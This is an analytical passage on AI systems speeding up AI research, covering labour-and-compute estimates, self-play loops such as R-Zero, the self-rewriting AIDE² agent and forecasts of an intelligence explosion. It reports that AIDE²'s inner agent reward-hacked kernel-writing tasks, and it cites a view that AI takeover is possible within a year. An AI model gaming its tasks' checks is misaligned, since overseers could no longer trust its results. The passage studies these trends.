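Cotra first separates software from chips. Effective compute grows through both, so if chips kept their old pace, software must have sped up by more than a factor of two. If software used to supply a share s of the doublings, its pace must have risen by a factor of 1 + 1/s. That factor is 3 if the share was a half and 2.5 if it was two thirds, which is the range she considers reasonable. She widens the estimate to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

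The growth rates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* imply a lower software share, of 30% to 53%, which would require software progress to speed up by a factor of 2.9 to 4.3. If AI alone made overall progress only 1.7 times as fast, as METR's guess implies, the factor falls to between 2.3 and 3.3. Cotra's range is therefore reasonable for AI's contribution but may be too low for the whole speed-up. It would also be too low if Anthropic's training compute has been growing more slowly than before, since software would have had to make up the difference.

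The second step converts the rate of software progress into the labour needed to achieve it. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so finding compute multipliers 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour, the square of the speedup. Other weights give very different answers.

| Weight of labour | Labour needed for twice the pace | Labour needed for three times the pace |
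|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 3.9 times |

Whitfill and Wu's results diverge, so they give no reason to prefer the middle row. The formula may also be wrong, because it always allows enough labour to make up for a lack of chips. If research output were instead the harmonic mean of labour (L) and experiment compute (E), 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/E), then with E fixed, even infinite labour could at most double output, and a threefold speed-up would be impossible.

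AI may also make better use of each experiment. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experiment compute that the best experts needed. Under Cotra's equal weights, a laboratory would need 6.25 times the labour to find compute multipliers 2.5 times as fast. If its real experiments became 2.3 times as efficient, it would need only 2.7 times the labour.

Finally, Cotra adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that has been moving faster for several months has used up more of the easy ones, so she raises her estimate to perhaps 10 times the labour, though she says much more or much less is plausible. The adjustment could easily be larger. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year, then grew 2.5 times as fast for six months. With β = 0.6 and equal weights, keeping up that pace would now take about 17 times the labour. According to Mowshowitz's summary of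 METR's report, METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, which would favour a smaller adjustment.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But her estimate of Anthropic's labour is so high because it assumes that each extra unit of labour contributes little, and this also makes compounding difficult, since each further increase in speed requires much more labour. If software supplied half of the old progress, going twice as fast takes 9 times the labour and going four times as fast takes 49 times, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

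### A parallel condition for environments

A similar condition applies to environments, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose each model builds the environments that train its successor. Each new model produces useful environments g times as fast as the one before, but each equal gain in capability requires d times as many environments as the last. Each round then takes d ÷ g times as long as the previous one, so progress accelerates if g is greater than d.

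If g is 1.5, d is 1.3 and the first round takes six months, the next two take 5.2 and 4.5 months. If d is 2 instead, they take 8 and 10.7 months. There are two reasons why d is probably above 1. As a model improves, tasks near the limit of its ability get longer, so each attempt uses more compute. Its remaining weaknesses may also be in fields where tasks are harder to write.

Only useful environments count towards g, meaning those that have a correct grader, suit the model's ability and teach something new. If a model writes twice as many tasks as its predecessor but the share with wrong graders rises from 10% to 55%, the number with correct graders stays the same. Human experts can prevent such errors, but they don't work faster when the model improves, so their time then limits the loop much as a fixed stock of chips limits research.

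### Models that write and mark their own problems

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) ran such a loop with no outside source of answers. One copy of a small model, the Challenger, learns to write mathematics problems. Another copy, the Solver, answers each problem ten times, and the method treats its most common answer as correct. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers match that answer. The Solver then trains on problems where three to seven answers matched, and the cycle repeats.

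The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base. Huang, Yu and colleagues checked 200 problems from each of the first three rounds against answers from GPT-4o.

| Round | Average score in mathematics | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% |
| 4 | 46.5 | |

The model made most of its gains in the first round and got worse in the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after one round and one with 1.7 billion after two, so the larger model still declined, but later. The Challenger's problems became harder, and the Solver from the first round got 59% of the first set right but only 47% of the third. However, the Solver's majority vote, which supplied the labels, was less reliable on harder problems, so the labels got worse.

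The worsening labels probably contributed to the decline, but they may not be the only cause. The score still rose slightly in the third round, when more than a third of the labels were wrong. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so the accuracy figures are approximate.

Other experiments suggest that the source of the answers matters a great deal. In *AERO* (2026), the accuracy of majority voting fell to 35% by the fifth round. A method that made the model correct its own answers independently did better, but its accuracy also fell as the problems got harder. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), by contrast, the labels became more accurate over three rounds. There the model labelled problems from an existing collection and trained on the ones it answered consistently, instead of inventing harder and harder problems.

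New material from outside can also keep a loop going. *RemoteZero* (2026) trained a model in geospatial reasoning over six rounds, and its test accuracy rose from 63.2% to 71.3% before levelling off. When the researchers doubled the pool of data at each stage, the model continued to improve, so they attributed the plateau mainly to limited data. EvoEnv avoids R-Zero's problem by having a program compute the answers. A model that learns only from its own judgements seems to run out of reliable training signal quickly, which favours the version of the environment account in which models convert code, records and other outside data into environments.

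### An agent that rewrites its own code

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct test of the research loop. In AIDE², a system built by the company Weco AI, an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent that does AI research. The outer agent proposes a change, tests the new version on a set of AI R&D tasks with a fixed budget, and keeps the change if the score on hidden data improves. It changes only the code around the language models, such as how the inner agent chooses which idea to pursue and what it remembers, and leaves the models' weights the same.

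Over eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The inner agent also matched or beat Weco's agent on four benchmarks that were not used for selection, including one on weather forecasting. Its rate of reward hacking on a set of kernel-writing tasks fell from 55% to 32%, although the selection process never measured this.

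However, Weco's human-designed agent proposed all the rewrites in that run. The results show that an agent can improve a research agent, but they don't show that the improved agent is better at making further improvements, which acceleration requires. Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they call the ignition test. They put the best agent from the first 50 steps in the outer role for three runs of 50 steps, and did the same with the human-designed agent. Every run started with the same inner agent to improve.

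The average final score was 0.780 with the improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-designed one. The improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps instead of 40, so it may have been faster. But the researchers considered the test inconclusive because each agent had three runs and the results differed widely between runs. They said a decisive test would cost too much.

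Srikanth and colleagues report that most of the cost comes from evaluating rewrites. One agent can propose a rewrite quickly, but evaluating it requires running a complete research agent on every task several times. The team therefore used a strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, for the proposals and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash for the agents under test. If evaluation made up 80% of the cost, making proposals ten times cheaper would reduce the total by only 18%. Better proposals would still help, because fewer would fail, but the laboratory would have to pay to test each one.

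Environment building has the same problem. For every 8,000 problems that R-Zero's Challenger writes, the Solver has to produce 80,000 answers to determine which problems to keep. Checking can also stop being informative. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that agents that improve their own code usually stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can measure, and reports a method for overcoming this limit.

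### Greenblatt's argument from the trend

In a 2025 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt considered whether AI-built environments would accelerate progress. He counted better environments among the advances needed just to keep progress on trend. He accepted that AI-built environments could in principle speed progress up, but saw little evidence that this was happening.

Greenblatt expected the benefits of AI-built environments to arrive gradually, because models would be able to help people build mediocre environments long before they could build high-quality ones alone. He saw no reason for the sudden change that some people expected once models reached that second stage. He still allowed for surprises. He counted perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years that had clearly broken the trend, large-scale deep learning and generative pretraining, which suggests roughly one per decade.

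His forecasts for the pace of progress now look too slow.

| Greenblatt's expectation | What has happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| In three years, models complete half of month-long tasks that are self-contained and easy to check | Time horizons have grown faster than this requires |
| In about three years, models complete 24-hour tasks 80% of the time, roughly what building a new class of environment takes | Horizons at 80% have grown more slowly than those at 50% |
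| In 2026, AI makes progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast | METR's estimates imply about 1.7 times at Anthropic |
| If progress stays on trend, full automation of AI R&D within three years is unlikely | Still open, but progress has not stayed on trend |

A working month is about 167 hours. To go from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes to a month in three years, the horizon would have to double about every six months. At that pace, models would reach 12 hours around October 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

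His argument about environments has held up better than his dates. He was answering the claim that better environments in particular would push progress above the trend, and the public evidence doesn't show that they caused the acceleration. But the acceleration weakens any argument that relies on the trend continuing. Environments helped to produce the old trend, but we can't infer from that how much they will contribute once models build most of them.

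### Is building environments one skill?

The strength of the environment loop depends on whether a model can learn to build environments in general. One reason to think it can is that the steps are much the same in every field. The builder has to find a realistic task, collect the materials, write a grader, look for ways to cheat it and adjust the difficulty. A model could practise all of these on code and mathematics, then apply them to accounting. Cunningham and colleagues think it may be possible to automate the supply of post-training data, and point out that people are only beginning to learn how to build good RL environments. In Chen, Li and colleagues' grid experiment, training on the task made the model better at choosing its own practice problems, which is a little evidence that a model can learn this general skill.

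However, the hardest step may be knowing what counts as good work. An expert in debugging may not know how to grade a merger negotiation, and the shortage of skilled attackers that McIntyre describes suggests that general ability does not replace experience in the field. If this knowledge is specific to each field, the feedback loop would run separately in each one. Models could then improve rapidly at code and mathematics, where they can write correct graders, without getting much better at building environments for law.

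Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar possibility for AI research. The research loop needs only the narrow abilities that help find better algorithms. Those abilities could improve at an accelerating rate while broader ones, such as running a business, improve at an ordinary pace. A breakthrough in learning from few examples might close the gap, because each new field would then require fewer training environments.

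A laboratory could test whether skill at building environments is general by training a model to build them for code, mathematics and spreadsheets, then having it build some for law. It would train one copy of a second model on these legal environments and another copy on environments built by lawyers, then have legal experts compare the two copies' work. Using the result as a reward for the model that builds environments would be much harder, because each reward would require a separate training run.

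### Forecasts from Erdil to Kokotajlo

Researchers who have seen the same public evidence still disagree about whether the research loop will lead to runaway progress. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, discussed this with Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

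Erdil traces most of the difference to one premise, the software-only singularity. This is the idea that AI systems could keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, not counting data that models generate. The improvement would continue through many orders of magnitude and might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give the idea much credence. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot.

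The premise of ten years of progress in six months requires 20 times the normal pace. Under the growth condition, if aλ exceeds β by 0.2, growth becomes 20 times as fast only after software efficiency has improved about 3 million-fold. If the difference is 0.4, about 1,800-fold is enough. Both figures assume that the exponents stay the same even as ideas get harder to find, experiments remain limited and some methods may only help in larger training runs. Someone can therefore accept that AI is speeding up research today and still doubt that it will lead to an explosion.

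Many forecasts have moved towards Kokotajlo's since METR published its assessment. In August, he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and he was the most bullish member of his team. Lifland and colleagues report that everyone on the team now thinks it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. By comparison, in METR's August 2025 survey, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

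Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, takes a more moderate view, which he calls "lossy self-improvement". He thinks that the research AI can automate is too narrow to speed up progress massively, that adding more agents brings diminishing returns, and that AI can do little about company politics or shortages of resources. In his view, AI will mainly keep progress going as each step gets more expensive. In the formula, that would mean aλ stays close to β. He would change his mind if AI began to make foundational breakthroughs that require imagination.

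Lambert also warns against confusing self-improvement with the effects of running thousands of agents at once. Running that many can speed up work on measurable problems for a while even if the agents never get better at research. He expects AI to make designing and testing experiments ten times as fast fairly soon, but not forming hypotheses or building intuition. In Patel's September discussion, as Lambert summarizes it, Schulman expected AI to make researchers ten times as productive in about two years, while O'Neill expected this to take five to ten. Less than two months later, Cotra estimated that Anthropic's researchers might already be ten times as productive.

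The software-only premise fixes the amount of outside data but lets AI systems generate any amount of their own, including training environments. An explosion on fixed chips could therefore come from better algorithms, better environments or both, so the premise does not settle which of the two loops matters more. If the explosion depended mainly on environments, the models would have to avoid R-Zero's problem, in which the answers became less reliable as the tasks got harder.
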